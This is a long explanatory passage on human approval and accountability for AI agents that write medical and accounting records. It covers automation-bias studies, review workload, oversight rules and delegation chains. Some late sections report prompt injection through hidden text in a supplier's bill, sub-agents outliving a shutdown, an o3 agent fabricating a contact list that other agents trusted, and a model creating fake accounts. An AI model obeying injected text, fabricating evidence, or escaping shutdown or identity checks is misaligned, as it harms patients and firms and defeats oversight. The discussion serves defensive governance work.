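Holding approvers accountable may also affect what they approve. In an experiment by Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 652 adults read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. According to Nonalgorithmic, 56.3 percent sided with the patient when no AI was involved and 72.9 percent when an AI had flagged the bleed. A doctor who knows this may hesitate to overrule an agent, even when the agent is wrong. The share siding with the patient after an AI flag fell to 48.8 percent when participants learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms,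 so a clinic that records its agents' error rates may make it safer for doctors to disagree with them.

### What the AMA and the EU ask for

In October 2026 the AMA issued a governance framework for agentic AI. Its central principle is that AI must earn clinical authority through evidence, and it uses four questions to guide decisions on liability and licensure (Bruce 2026, *AMA*). "Earn" suggests that the AMA accepts in principle that an agent could one day act without a doctor confirming each case. That would be less strict than its existing policy on records, which requires physicians to do a final review of anything AI generates on their behalf. Utah's stages are one way for an agent to earn that authority, and the arithmetic above shows roughly how much evidence a few hundred cases provide.

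The EU's 2024 AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI but doesn't generally require anyone to approve each output. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. Under Article 14, developers must design the systems so that overseers can understand their limits, avoid relying on them too readily, override their output and stop them. The Act requires two people to confirm a result only for certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features.

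On these terms, a receptionist could not oversee Dr Rao's agents because she lacks the competence, and Dr Rao could not oversee them if the clinic gave her no way to stop them. In Europe, the reconciliation agent might well be covered, because software that informs treatment decisions often counts as a medical device needing outside certification, which makes it high-risk. Ms Lee's accrual agent probably would not be covered, because the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include bookkeeping.

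The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026 for the uses on its list, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

### Sorting writes by harm and reversibility

A compromise is to require case-by-case approval only for the writes that could do the most damage. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy follows this principle when choosing pilots. It is less willing to test a use if a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo.

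Hughes (2026), in *Healthcare AI Governance*, argues that hospitals base permissions on the wrong criterion. Their access controls developed around who may see which data, but he thinks the important questions for an agent are whether its action is reversible, whether it touches a live system of record, and how far the effects spread before a person notices. A mistake in a medication list can kill someone, even though the list may be in the same chart and under the same privacy rules as a pharmacy's phone number.

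Elggren, Qiu and Norton (2026), of the accounting firm Crowe, sort financial reporting tasks into three tiers in *AI for ICFR*, a guide to AI in internal control over financial reporting. In the highest tier, which covers manual journal entries, estimates and forecasts, a person approves the output before it is used. In the middle tier, which covers accounts payable accruals and reconciliations, people monitor the process and step in when something looks exceptional. Data extraction is in the lowest tier and gets periodic review. They say management remains accountable in every tier, and COSO likewise ties the amount of checking to the risk.

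Ms Lee's $48,200 entry shows two weaknesses in such a scheme. The entry could belong in the middle tier because it is an accrual, or in the highest because it is an estimate. If the company chose the middle tier, the entry would have gone through because $48,200 was almost exactly what the firm usually charged, even though the month was unusual and the amount was wrong.

Reversibility alone is also a poor guide, since an organisation can't reverse an error that nobody has noticed. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care*, use a broader idea, recoverability. They developed it for AI that acts physically, such as machines that reposition patients, but it transfers well to records. A failure is recoverable if people can detect it, interrupt it, and reverse it or make up for it clinically, and if its consequences are limited. Under their approach, a system gets less authority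 where failures are harder to recover from, no matter how competent it has proved.

| Test | Warfarin left on the list | Accrual overstated by $24,100 |
|---|---|---|
| Can staff detect it? | Only if someone compares the lists | Yes, when the bill arrives |
| Can they interrupt it? | Until the patient takes both drugs | Until the company reports the month's figures |
| Can they undo it? | The entry, but not a bleed | Yes, with a reversing entry |
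| Is the damage limited? | To one patient, but possibly fatal | To one month's profit figure |

The tiers also treat each entry separately. If the accrual agent overstated 400 small bills by $500 each, no single entry would reach a sensible threshold, but the accounts would be wrong by $200,000. A company can partly guard against this by capping the total an agent may post without approval, as ChainIT's design does for payments.

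The software that stores the records should also assign each write's tier, using facts it can check itself, such as the class of drug or the account and amount. It should ignore the agent's own description, because an agent that misreads a discharge summary could also describe stopping warfarin as routine cleanup of the medication list.

Physicians who hold to the AMA's existing policy would reject standing delegation for records written on their behalf, even in the lowest tier. Their position is simpler to enforce and avoids arguments about what counts as low risk. But it requires the same review for a corrected phone number as for a changed blood thinner, and if checking takes 20 hours a day, reviewers would probably give the blood thinner too little attention.

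Under such tiers, the writing agent could correct pharmacy details under a standing delegation, and the systems manager would be accountable for the corrections. The agent would have to show Dr Rao "add apixaban, end warfarin" beside the discharge summary and wait for her decision. The entry would carry her name because she made that decision. The accrual agent could post small accruals up to a monthly total that the accounting manager had set and agreed to answer for. The $48,200 accrual would need the manager's approval if it exceeded the company's limit for a single estimate, or if the plant's schedule showed a shutdown that month.

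## Do human reviewers catch the errors they sign for?

Showing Dr Rao "add apixaban, end warfarin" beside the discharge summary protects her patient only if she notices when the two disagree. Likewise, the accounting manager has to notice if the $48,200 is wrong. When researchers gave clinicians AI output containing known mistakes, the clinicians often let the mistakes through. Almost nobody has tested accountants this way.

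### Four bad drafts out of 18

The experiment closest to Dr Rao's situation is a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine*. They recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 sites in the Baltimore–Washington area, according to PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*. The physicians saw 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that they could edit before "sending". Four of the drafts contained errors.

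Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians did too little about the errors, according to epocrates, a medical reference service, so a given error had roughly a 25 to 35 percent chance of being properly corrected. The sample was small and came from one hospital system. Doctors may take less care when they know that no patient will read the reply, but these doctors also had no waiting patients to rush them.

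Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It leads to two types of mistake, according to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper that applies the idea to AI security auditors. People follow wrong advice, which is an error of commission, or they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, which is an error of omission. Dr Rao would make an error of commission if she approved a wrong dose that an agent proposed, and an error of omission if she approved a list on which the agent had left warfarin without flagging it.

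People skip checks more often under mental strain, according to older research summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people also defer more to a machine when its answer is hard to verify. Reviewers in a busy clinic could easily face both conditions.

### What wrong advice does to clinicians

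Biro's physicians might have missed some of the errors even if a colleague had written the drafts. Other experiments measure the AI's influence more directly by comparing how clinicians perform with and without wrong advice.

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

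| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The product was fictional, and a real one would probably make fewer than 12 mistakes in 40, so hospitals shouldn't expect these exact figures.

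In a 2023 study, Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 US hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. The clinicians' accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model. When the model also displayed an image to explain its prediction, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points. *AI Consilium* (2026), which reviews this and other trials, concludes that visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

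Training doesn't seem to be enough either. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues randomly assigned 44 physicians to two groups. All had taken a course in using AI. One group received sound advice from a language model, and the other received advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases. The physicians given sound advice scored about 85 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 73 percent for those given the flawed advice.

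A larger trial used the real mistakes of a working model. Pathologists examined lung tissue with and without the model's help, and *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports 5,264 diagnoses made with it. The model was wrong in 120 of these. The pathologists reached the correct diagnosis in 26 of the 120 and agreed with the model's mistake in 93.

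Automation bias explains only some of those 93 failures. In 12 of them, the pathologist had been right without the AI and changed to the wrong answer. In the other 81, the pathologist had already been wrong without it. Many of the cases the model got wrong were apparently hard for people too, which makes human review a less reliable way to catch the AI's errors.

The model still did far more good than harm, since pathologists changed from a wrong diagnosis to a correct one in 477 cases. A human with AI can therefore outperform a human alone, even though the human is poor at catching the AI's errors. It is less clear whether the human improves on the AI. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI help improved doctors' diagnoses, but according to *AI Consilium*, the doctors with AI were not clearly better than the AI alone.

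The trials after Biro's all studied diagnosis, where the reviewer has to solve a difficult problem. Comparing a medication list with a discharge summary is easier, so Dr Rao might do better than the radiologists did if she opens the summary.

### Errors in notes that doctors have signed

Signed notes are a more realistic test than an experiment because the doctor has formally accepted their content. There are few counts of the errors that remain in signed notes from today's AI scribes. The best-known figures come from older speech-recognition software, which types what a doctor dictates.

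Zhou and colleagues (2018) measured errors in 217 dictated notes at three stages. The speech recognition software made about 7.4 errors per 100 words. The rate fell to 0.4 after a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and to 0.3 after the doctor reviewed and signed it. About two in five signed notes still contained at least one error, though most of these errors were not clinically significant.

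The transcriptionists made nearly all of the corrections. If a clinic replaces dictation and transcription with an AI scribe, the doctor who signs may be the only person who reads the note. A language model's mistakes are also harder to spot than misheard words, because a sentence like "Patient denies chest pain" reads normally even if the patient never mentioned chest pain.

### Little evidence from accounting

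There seems to be no published experiment in which accountants reviewed AI-drafted journal entries with planted errors. The nearest research suggests a different bias among auditors. Commerford and colleagues (2022) gave auditors evidence that contradicted a company's complex estimate. The auditors proposed smaller corrections when they believed the evidence came from an AI system rather than a human specialist.

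The radiologists trusted the AI too much and those auditors trusted it too little, but the auditors could rely on a figure from management instead. An accounting manager who reviews the $48,200 has only the agent's figure, so the radiologists may be the better comparison.

Field research has mostly measured speed. Choi and Xie (2025) found that small and medium-sized firms that used AI closed their monthly books about 7.5 days sooner, but did not test whether anyone would catch planted errors. A company whose main control over AI-drafted accruals is a manager's approval therefore has no good published estimate of how many errors the manager will miss, and would have to measure that itself.

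### Two thousand writes a day

Suppose agents at a group of clinics make 2,000 writes a day and a person must approve each one. At 30 seconds per write, that takes

2,000 × 30 seconds = 60,000 seconds, or about 16.7 hours

which is more than two people can do in a working day without breaks. If 1 percent of the writes are wrong and reviewers catch 60 percent of the errors, then

2,000 × 0.01 = 20 errors, and 20 × (1 − 0.6) = 8 errors still enter the record.

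Over 250 working days, that would be 2,000 errors, all approved by a human. These inputs are invented, and 60 percent is generous compared with Biro's result.

| Share of errors caught | Caught per day | Enter the record per day |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12 | 8 |
| 35%, upper end in Biro's simulation | 7 | 13 |
| 25%, lower end in Biro's simulation | 5 | 15 |

Reviewers also sometimes wrongly change correct entries. This example has 1,980 correct entries a day, so if reviewers wrongly changed 0.6 percent of them, they would add as many errors as they removed.

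A reviewer can barely open the discharge summary in thirty seconds. At two minutes per write, the review would take almost 67 hours a day. Correcting poor drafts takes even longer. A Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 primary care conversations found that AI-drafted replies can add editing work, according to C4TBH's *AI drafts for patient portal replies may increase primary care clinician editing*.

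Reviewers may also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to search simulated X-ray images of luggage for tools. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the bags contained one, but 30 percent when only one bag in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything seem to stop looking sooner. Biro planted errors in 22 percent of the drafts and Dratsch in 30 percent of the later mammograms, so reviewers who see one error in a hundred entries could do worse than the participants in either study.

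### The Financial Stability Board on monitoring agents

In finance, the Financial Stability Board's consultation report *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (June 2026) similarly warns of "the impracticality of real-time human monitoring of agent decisions as their use scales". An agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps and go wrong at any of them, and staff may not find out in time to intervene. The report also lists misconceptions that weaken oversight, including the assumption that involving a human makes it effective.

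The Financial Stability Board would vary the form of oversight with the risk. A person might approve every decision where accuracy matters more than speed, as with a health insurance claim. For highly autonomous agents, people would mainly set limits and decide how much freedom to allow, though payments above a certain value might still need one or two human approvals. The Board expects AI will have to do some of the monitoring and alert people to problems. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* attributes this approach to the limits of human review at scale.

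Firms should also investigate reviewers who approve everything an agent recommends, which the report calls "rubber-stamping". But it's hard to tell how well someone reviews from their approval rate alone. In the clinics' example, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 percent of the writes, one who catches 60 percent of the errors would approve 99.4 percent, and one who never reads anything would approve 100 percent.

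The final version, published on 15 October, calls for closer oversight of higher-risk uses and clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. According to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), it also drops a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", because agents do not reason like humans. The practices are voluntary (DIGIT, *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services*, 2026).

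The June report adds that institutions and individuals keep ultimate accountability even when machines do most of the monitoring. Holding an individual accountable is hard to justify when that person had no practical way to see the error.

### The moral crumple zone

In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that a person can become a "moral crumple zone" in an automated system. When the system fails, the blame falls on the nearest human operator, who had little control over what the system did. This protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

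One of her examples is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while driving itself. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber for failing to oversee its drivers properly or guard against their growing complacency.

Dr Rao could end up in the same position. Suppose her clinic gives her 200 AI-drafted changes to approve between patients, and she misses the one that leaves warfarin on the list. The log would show her approval and when she gave it, but probably not that she had 30 seconds per entry or that the clinic had rejected her request for more time. Stronger proof that she approved the change makes it easier to blame her alone. A clinic could make the record fairer by saving how many items were in her queue and how long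 each was on her screen.

### Green's critique of oversight rules

The legal scholar and data scientist Ben Green takes the argument from individuals to policy. In a 2022 paper he examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms, and argued:

1. These policies assume that people can catch an algorithm's mistakes.
2. The evidence suggests that people mostly can't.
3. So the policies provide little protection.
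4. They also make it easier to adopt flawed algorithms, because officials can point to the human as a safeguard.

Green thinks the fourth step makes a weak oversight rule worse than useless. A hospital might refuse to buy an agent that got 1 percent of medication changes wrong, but accept it if a doctor had to approve each change, even though nobody had measured how many errors doctors catch. Green would require an organisation to show, before it uses an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the task and that the proposed oversight works.

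His second step is well supported for clinicians, at least as a warning. The fourth is harder to test because it depends on what organisations would have done without the rule. Clerks and doctors also make mistakes in records, so to judge his remedy fairly, the hospital should ask whether the agent and its reviewer together make fewer harmful errors than the staff did before. The lung trial shows that this is possible even when the reviewer rarely catches the AI's mistakes.

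### A name can help after review has failed

A signature also lets people trace an error to the person who approved it, even if that person isn't good at catching errors. If Dr Rao approves a list with two blood thinners and a nurse notices, the nurse knows which doctor made the decision and the patient knows whose decision to challenge. The clinic can also check everything else Dr Rao approved in the same hurried hour.

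This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the evidence makes names pointless, but it justifies recording a name, not requiring a review. If a signature is only for correction and redress, the clinic could record the responsible doctor automatically and use the 16.7 hours for something more useful. It would have to mark the entry as unreviewed so that nobody mistook the name for an approval. High-risk entries would still need an effective review, because correcting the list comes too late for a patient who has already bled.

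### How to make reviewers catch more

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer reduces over-reliance, according to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*. Dr Rao would read the discharge summary and choose the blood thinner herself before the software showed her the agent's version. The accounting manager would write down a rough figure for maintenance before seeing the $48,200, and might remember that half the plant was shut. This method takes up most of the time the agent was meant to save, and Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that people liked the most effective designs least. It is better suited to important entries, such as the choice of blood thinner, than to minor ones, such as a pharmacy's phone number.

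Highlighting changes takes less effort but can make some errors easier to miss. *Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations can increase over-reliance but reduce it when they make the output easy to verify. A screen that puts "apixaban added" next to the relevant line of the discharge summary should therefore help. But if the agent adds apixaban and fails to stop warfarin, the highlighted change is correct and the mistake is in a line that did not change. Highlighting could draw Dr Rao's attention away from that line. She would need to see the whole medication list, ideally with a separate drug-interaction check that flags the two blood thinners.

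A second reviewer helps only if the second review is independent. In the clinics' example, two independent reviewers who each catch 60 percent would let through

20 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 3.2 errors a day

instead of 8, for up to twice the hours. Real reviewers are seldom so independent. Westbrook and colleagues (2021) observed nurses giving 5,140 doses of medicine in an Australian children's hospital. The nurses nearly always carried out the double checks that the hospital required, but the second nurse usually knew the first one's answer already. Those checks prevented no more errors than a single check did. The transcriptionists in Zhou's study did better, perhaps because correcting the text was their whole job.

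Organizations can plant test errors to check whether reviewers are paying attention. Airports do this with software that inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener responds. Such tests may also improve performance, since Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that short practice sessions with frequent targets and immediate feedback made people miss fewer rare targets. For regulated records, the fake entry must stay in the approval queue, and the software must delete it even if the reviewer approves it.

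A clinic would need many test errors to estimate a reviewer's detection rate precisely. If a reviewer catches 30 out of 50, the estimated rate is 60 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 46 to 74 percent. At five test errors a month, even that precision would take ten months to reach. The clinic could get a result sooner by pooling results across reviewers, which would also make the exercise a test of the system rather than a way to find someone to blame.

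With sampling, reviewers check only some of the agent's entries. The Financial Stability Board suggests periodic spot checks of AI output, and Utah's prescribing pilots use samples in their later stages. A random sample shows whether the agent's error rate is rising, but it doesn't catch errors in the entries outside the sample, so it makes sense for low-risk entries but not for those involving blood thinners.

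The hours that sampling frees could go to the riskiest entries. Suppose the clinics' reviewers spend five minutes on each of the 200 riskiest of the day's 2,000 entries, which again takes 16.7 hours. If those 200 contain half of the 20 errors, and reviewers with more time catch nine of those ten, eleven errors would enter the record, compared with eight when reviewers glanced at everything. But only one of the eleven would be among the riskiest entries, compared with four under the quick review.

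## When does the chain fail to lead to a person?

Giving reviewers more time for the riskiest entries helps only if the clinic knows which entries came from agents and who should answer for them. *AI Identity* concluded in April that no system in production could settle who had authorised the final action once a task had passed from one agent to a second and then to a third. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), is more hopeful about agents that a single organisation runs. It treats a missing link between such an agent and a person as a gap in the organisation's own controls, which mature identity standards could already close.

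Both could be right, since a standard has no effect until somebody adopts it. A chain can fail by leading to nobody, or by leading to a real person who had nothing to do with the entry. The second failure is harder to notice.

### Schedules and events

Raut's design for transaction tokens allows a valid token that identifies no person, so the ledger can receive one if Ms Lee's month-end close starts automatically at midnight. The January version of Raut's draft had a separate field for the principal but let developers omit it for autonomous agents.

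The chain can also fail to lead to a person when an event starts the agent. For example, if a clinic lets its reconciliation agent start whenever a discharge summary arrives, the chain can end at the summary, which provides information but doesn't authorize the agent to act.

An auditor can find these entries by checking each token's subject against the staff directory. That test is less reliable for an agent that sometimes works for a person and sometimes alone. The OpenID Foundation, a standards body, has warned that current models can't track such agents, according to The Paypers' *OpenID Foundation warns of security flaws in AI agent identity*. If Ms Lee starts the accrual agent on Tuesday and a schedule starts it on Wednesday, the log may look the same on both days, so the record needs to include what triggered each run.

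The repair is to treat the schedule as a standing delegation. A named person approves the job, its limits and an end date, and the job stops if nobody renews it. If a company has 300 scheduled jobs and spends ten minutes renewing each one every quarter, the cost is

300 × 4 × 10 = 12,000 minutes, or 200 hours a year

which is about what the clinics' reviewers would spend on individual entries in 12 days. The weak point is a manager who renews all 300 without reading them.

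### Shared service accounts

Companies often let several programs share one service account, because every new login needs an owner, a set of permissions and a password that someone has to change. If the accrual agent, a payroll import and a reporting tool all post as "LEDGER-SVC", no one can tell from the log which of them posted the $48,200.

A separate login for each agent isn't always enough to trace a record to a person. Reid and colleagues point out that an agent may serve several people, so the organisation must also record whom it was serving on each task. They would also give every running copy of an agent its own identity. Otherwise, an investigator who knows that "the accrual agent" made an entry may still not know which of ten copies to examine.

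One login active on several machines at once is a warning sign. A more direct test is to pick 25 entries from the account and ask the finance department to name the person behind each. For old entries, the auditor can try matching posting times to the orchestrating agent's logs, but may not be able to tell apart two jobs that ran in the same minute.

Replacing a shared login is simple but tedious. Someone has to find every program that uses the login before switching it off, because missing one could stop the payroll. Some accounting software also costs more for each extra user.

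### Agents that use a person's own session

Some agents operate software through the screen, as a person would, and the easiest login to give them is the user's own. If Dr Rao's assistant works in a browser where she has already signed in, the chart logs all of the assistant's entries as hers.

An agent's entry under a person's name is worse than an entry with no name because nothing looks wrong. Security Boulevard's *Beyond Chatbots* (2025) asks how investigators could determine whether the person or the agent had acted. Sometimes the timing points to the agent, for example if 40 orders were entered under Dr Rao's name in a minute, or a chart was updated under her name while she was on a plane. An agent working at an ordinary pace during clinic hours leaves no such clue. Dr Rao then can't prove that a bad entry wasn't hers, and a doctor who did make a mistake could blame the agent.

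Reid and colleagues would stop agents from using their principal's credentials. The proper fix is to give the agent its own identity and a token that names both it and Dr Rao. That can be expensive with old software, since a clinic may be using a screen-driven agent because software can't access the chart any other way. As a stopgap, the clinic could create a second login for each clinician, such as "rao-agent", that only software may use. The log would then distinguish Dr Rao's work from her agents' work, but not one agent's work from another's.

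### Sub-agents outside the credential system

When Ms Lee's orchestrating agent creates helpers through the company's orchestration software, each helper can receive a credential derived from its parent's. But an agent that can write and run code might start a helper by calling a language model directly, and that helper would have no credential.

In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), a register that ties each AI agent to a legal person, with software that checks every action against machine-readable legal terms before the agent takes it. The terms state how many sub-agents an agent may create and what they may do, and each sub-agent gets a "child entry" under its parent. Blycha, Myint and colleagues acknowledge that a sub-agent that starts outside the approved interface has no delegated credential, so the limits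 on its parent's authority don't bind it.

Participating systems would refuse an unregistered helper agent, so this failure is fairly safe where every system checks. It is more dangerous where the ledger doesn't check, or where the helper borrows its parent's credential and the log records only the parent. AULA's software is supposed to block requests that a parent relays for an unregistered helper. Blycha and colleagues describe such protections as design claims that still need a formal specification, and have not yet reported results from their simulations.

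Sub-agents can also keep running unseen after someone shuts down the supervising agent that created them, as Reid and colleagues describe. They recommend shutdown signals that reach every sub-agent, time limits on each one, and a cap on how many can run at once. However, a tight time limit may stop a long job that was going well.

An auditor could compare the company's bill from its model provider with its list of agents. If the usage is far higher than the listed agents could explain, something else is running. The list is often incomplete. *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* (Acciarri and Sullivan, 2026) advises companies to include agents that employees built with low-code tools without the IT department's knowledge.

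In a discussion on Futurium, Stefano Valente, who wrote *The Interposition Problem*, proposes a stricter rule that would require explicit human permission every time an agent creates another. He argues that the first agent otherwise expands its own authority. His rule would keep the chain intact, but one month-end close might need hundreds of sub-agents, and Valente warns that constant requests lead people to approve without looking. Deciding the number and powers of sub-agents beforehand, as AULA does, seems more practical, but it requires an adapter for each major orchestration product, and Blycha and colleagues list those adapters as work still to do.

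### Vendor agents and split logs

If Dr Rao's reconciliation agent belonged to an outside vendor, the clinic's log would begin with the vendor's request, and everything before that would be in the vendor's log. Reid and colleagues propose that each company sign the records of its agents' actions and that all the companies share a way to identify agents and their principals. As with signed hops, the signature would commit the vendor to its account without proving it true.

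Logs can be split across platforms even within one company. Acciarri and Sullivan, who work at the accounting firm PwC, describe an unnamed technology company with agents on four vendors' platforms. One agent closed sales, another posted the revenue, a third bought outside services to fulfil the contracts, and a fourth updated commissions. Each action was authorised, and every platform passed its access review. After nine months, a manual analysis of margins found 87 deals on which the company had paid more in commission than it earned.

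The mechanism is plausible, although the case may be hypothetical and PwC sells advice on such problems. A shared transaction number would have let an auditor follow a sale from the quote to the commission. Somebody would still have had to compare the commission with the margin, because a delegation chain doesn't make that comparison.

Acciarri and Sullivan suggest choosing one agent-made transaction at random and trying to reconstruct it across every system involved. The clinic should run this test before it signs a contract. It should also get the vendor's part of the log at the time of each write, because a vendor that has gone out of business can't supply it three years later. A small clinic may not have the bargaining power to insist on this.

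Outside agents can also gain unearned trust by passing requests through inside ones. Raut's optional safeguard gives the whole chain the trust rating of its least trusted member. According to Blycha and colleagues, some banks go further and have begun to block other companies' agents from customer accounts because they can't tell what the customer authorised. A clinic could instead have a member of its own staff approve every vendor entry. That would satisfy the proposed rule without the vendor's help, but the staff would have to do the reviewing.

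### Chains that branch and rejoin

Dr Rao's assistant and a pharmacist's refill agent might both send the reconciliation agent a job about the same patient. If the reconciliation agent combines the jobs into one update, the entry traces back to two people. The nested "act" claims in a token describe a single chain of agents, so they can't record both routes. An auditor might notice that an entry in Dr Rao's name relied on a document that only the pharmacist's job had opened.

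Software can record such a history as a graph. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) compares a graph that both sides sign with a simpler signed list. In the list, only the company that receives a task authorises the link, so a thief with that company's key could forge a link showing that Dr Rao's clinic had delegated the job. In the graph, the clinic must also consent, so the stolen key is not enough. This protection works only if both companies run compatible software and take part in every handover.

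Branches also complicate withdrawing authority. If a chain splits in two and rejoins at each of three stages, there are 2³ = 8 routes from the person to the write. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, VERA, in which a shared agent keeps its access while at least one independent route remains valid. This is sensible, because cancelling Dr Rao's job shouldn't stop the pharmacist's. But unless the chart checks the route behind each write, the agent might finish Dr Rao's cancelled job on the pharmacist's authority.

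Even a complete graph may not show who made the mistake. Reid and colleagues use the term "diffuse causation" for harm that results from many individually reasonable actions, none of them decisive. The clinic's best option is to decide beforehand who answers for a combined update, whichever branch caused the problem.

### Authority that ends before the work does

In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company lets an agent spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. During the negotiation, which takes a few days, a manager realises the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's system. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new one. The company then has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

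The obvious fix is to check the agent's authority again just before each write. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) propose a delegation credential that is tied to a human owner and expires after a set time, or earlier if the owner withdraws it.

Stopping an agent halfway can do harm. If the clinic cancels the writing agent's authority after it has added apixaban but before it has ended warfarin, the patient's medication list will show two blood thinners. The chart should therefore save both changes or neither, and check the agent's authority immediately before saving.

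Standing delegations can also outlast the people who gave them. If Ms Lee resigns in November and the December close still runs in her name, the chain leads to someone who can no longer open the ledger. An auditor can find such entries by checking the authorisers against the personnel department's list of leavers. The company should suspend a leaver's delegations until a successor accepts them, though this could stop the close when it is due. The successor can correct Ms Lee's older entries but may not know what she intended, so the company should keep her original instructions.

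### When an intact chain misleads

Dr Rao asks her assistant to update the medication list, intending it to copy the hospital's changes. The agents also remove a cholesterol drug that the discharge summary doesn't mention. They have permission to change the list, and every signature is valid, but she never meant them to stop that drug. An auditor can detect this only by comparing her stored request with the result.

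*Bounded Agents* (2026) explains why tokens are poor at preventing such overreach. When a token is issued, it sets what the agent may do. It doesn't restrict which permitted actions the agent may combine, or account for what the agent has already done. The proposed remedy keeps a history of the session and rejects forbidden combinations, but someone has to list those combinations, and the list will omit any that nobody anticipated.

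Hostile text is a harder problem. A supplier's bill might contain, in tiny white letters, an instruction to change the supplier's bank account. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* notes that such text can alter an agent's behaviour after an authorisation check has succeeded. The chain would still lead to Ms Lee, who started the close but never saw the bill. The warning sign is a change that nothing in her request called for, made soon after an agent opened an outside document.

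The company could let one agent read bills and allow only another to write to the ledger. This isn't enough if the first can send the second a request to make the change. Reid and colleagues warn that language models tend to treat instructions from other agents as trustworthy, so the writing agent may accept the request as legitimate. A stronger design lets the reading agent pass on only fixed fields, such as an amount and a date, and has separate software check each write against Ms Lee's instructions. This makes the agents less flexible, and a false amount would still fit in the amount field.

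An agent may also have invented the cited evidence. In AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files, OpenAI's o3 model made up a contact list of 93 people. Another agent then created an empty file with a matching name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. According to Reid and colleagues, four agents searched for it for four days, even though people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. A journal entry that cited such a file would have complete provenance, so an auditor needs to open the source and check who created it.

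The person at the end of the chain may be fictitious. In October, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that a model had created fake accounts (AISI, 2026). Organisations must therefore verify the human's identity as well as the agent's.

### When the patient has an agent too

A patient's own agent might tell the clinic's agent that the patient stopped taking warfarin three weeks ago and ask it to remove the drug from the record. The patient knows better than anyone what they have been taking, but they have authority only to request the change.

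In the US, HIPAA lets patients request amendments to their records, but the provider decides whether to make them and normally has 60 days to act. The provider can refuse if the record is accurate and complete, and the patient can then add a statement of disagreement. Two agents could change the chart in a second without the provider making that decision.

Assistants designed for one user are prone to this kind of confusion. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of what happens when other people become involved. One danger it describes is that an assistant treats a third party's speech as its user's input. The clinic's agent might therefore follow the patient's message as though Dr Rao had sent it. It might also disclose too much in reply. Reid and colleagues cite research in which models summarising meetings leaked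 private information roughly 40 percent of the time, despite explicit instructions to protect it.

The clinic should keep two chains. The first shows that the patient, not an estranged relative, authorised the request. The second starts with the clinician who accepts or refuses it. An outside request that became a chart entry without that clinician's decision is a warning sign. Credentials can prove whom each agent works for, but not who is right. A patient who wants a diagnosis removed before applying for life insurance has a motive to request this even if the diagnosis is correct. Ms Lee's agents need the same separation. If the maintenance firm's agent says the bill will be $60,000, they should treat that as information about the bill, not as an instruction to post it.

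### Emergencies

Requiring a person's approval before an agent writes a record can also hurt someone. For example, an unconscious patient may be due to receive penicillin in four minutes when an agent finds an old letter describing a near-fatal reaction to the drug. The doctor on call is resuscitating somebody else. If the agent can't add an allergy warning until the doctor approves it, the warning may come too late.

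Let p be the probability that the agent's entry is wrong, D the harm that waiting does if the entry is right, and W the harm that acting does if it is wrong. If a human check would catch the error, acting first does less harm on average when

(1 − p)D > pW

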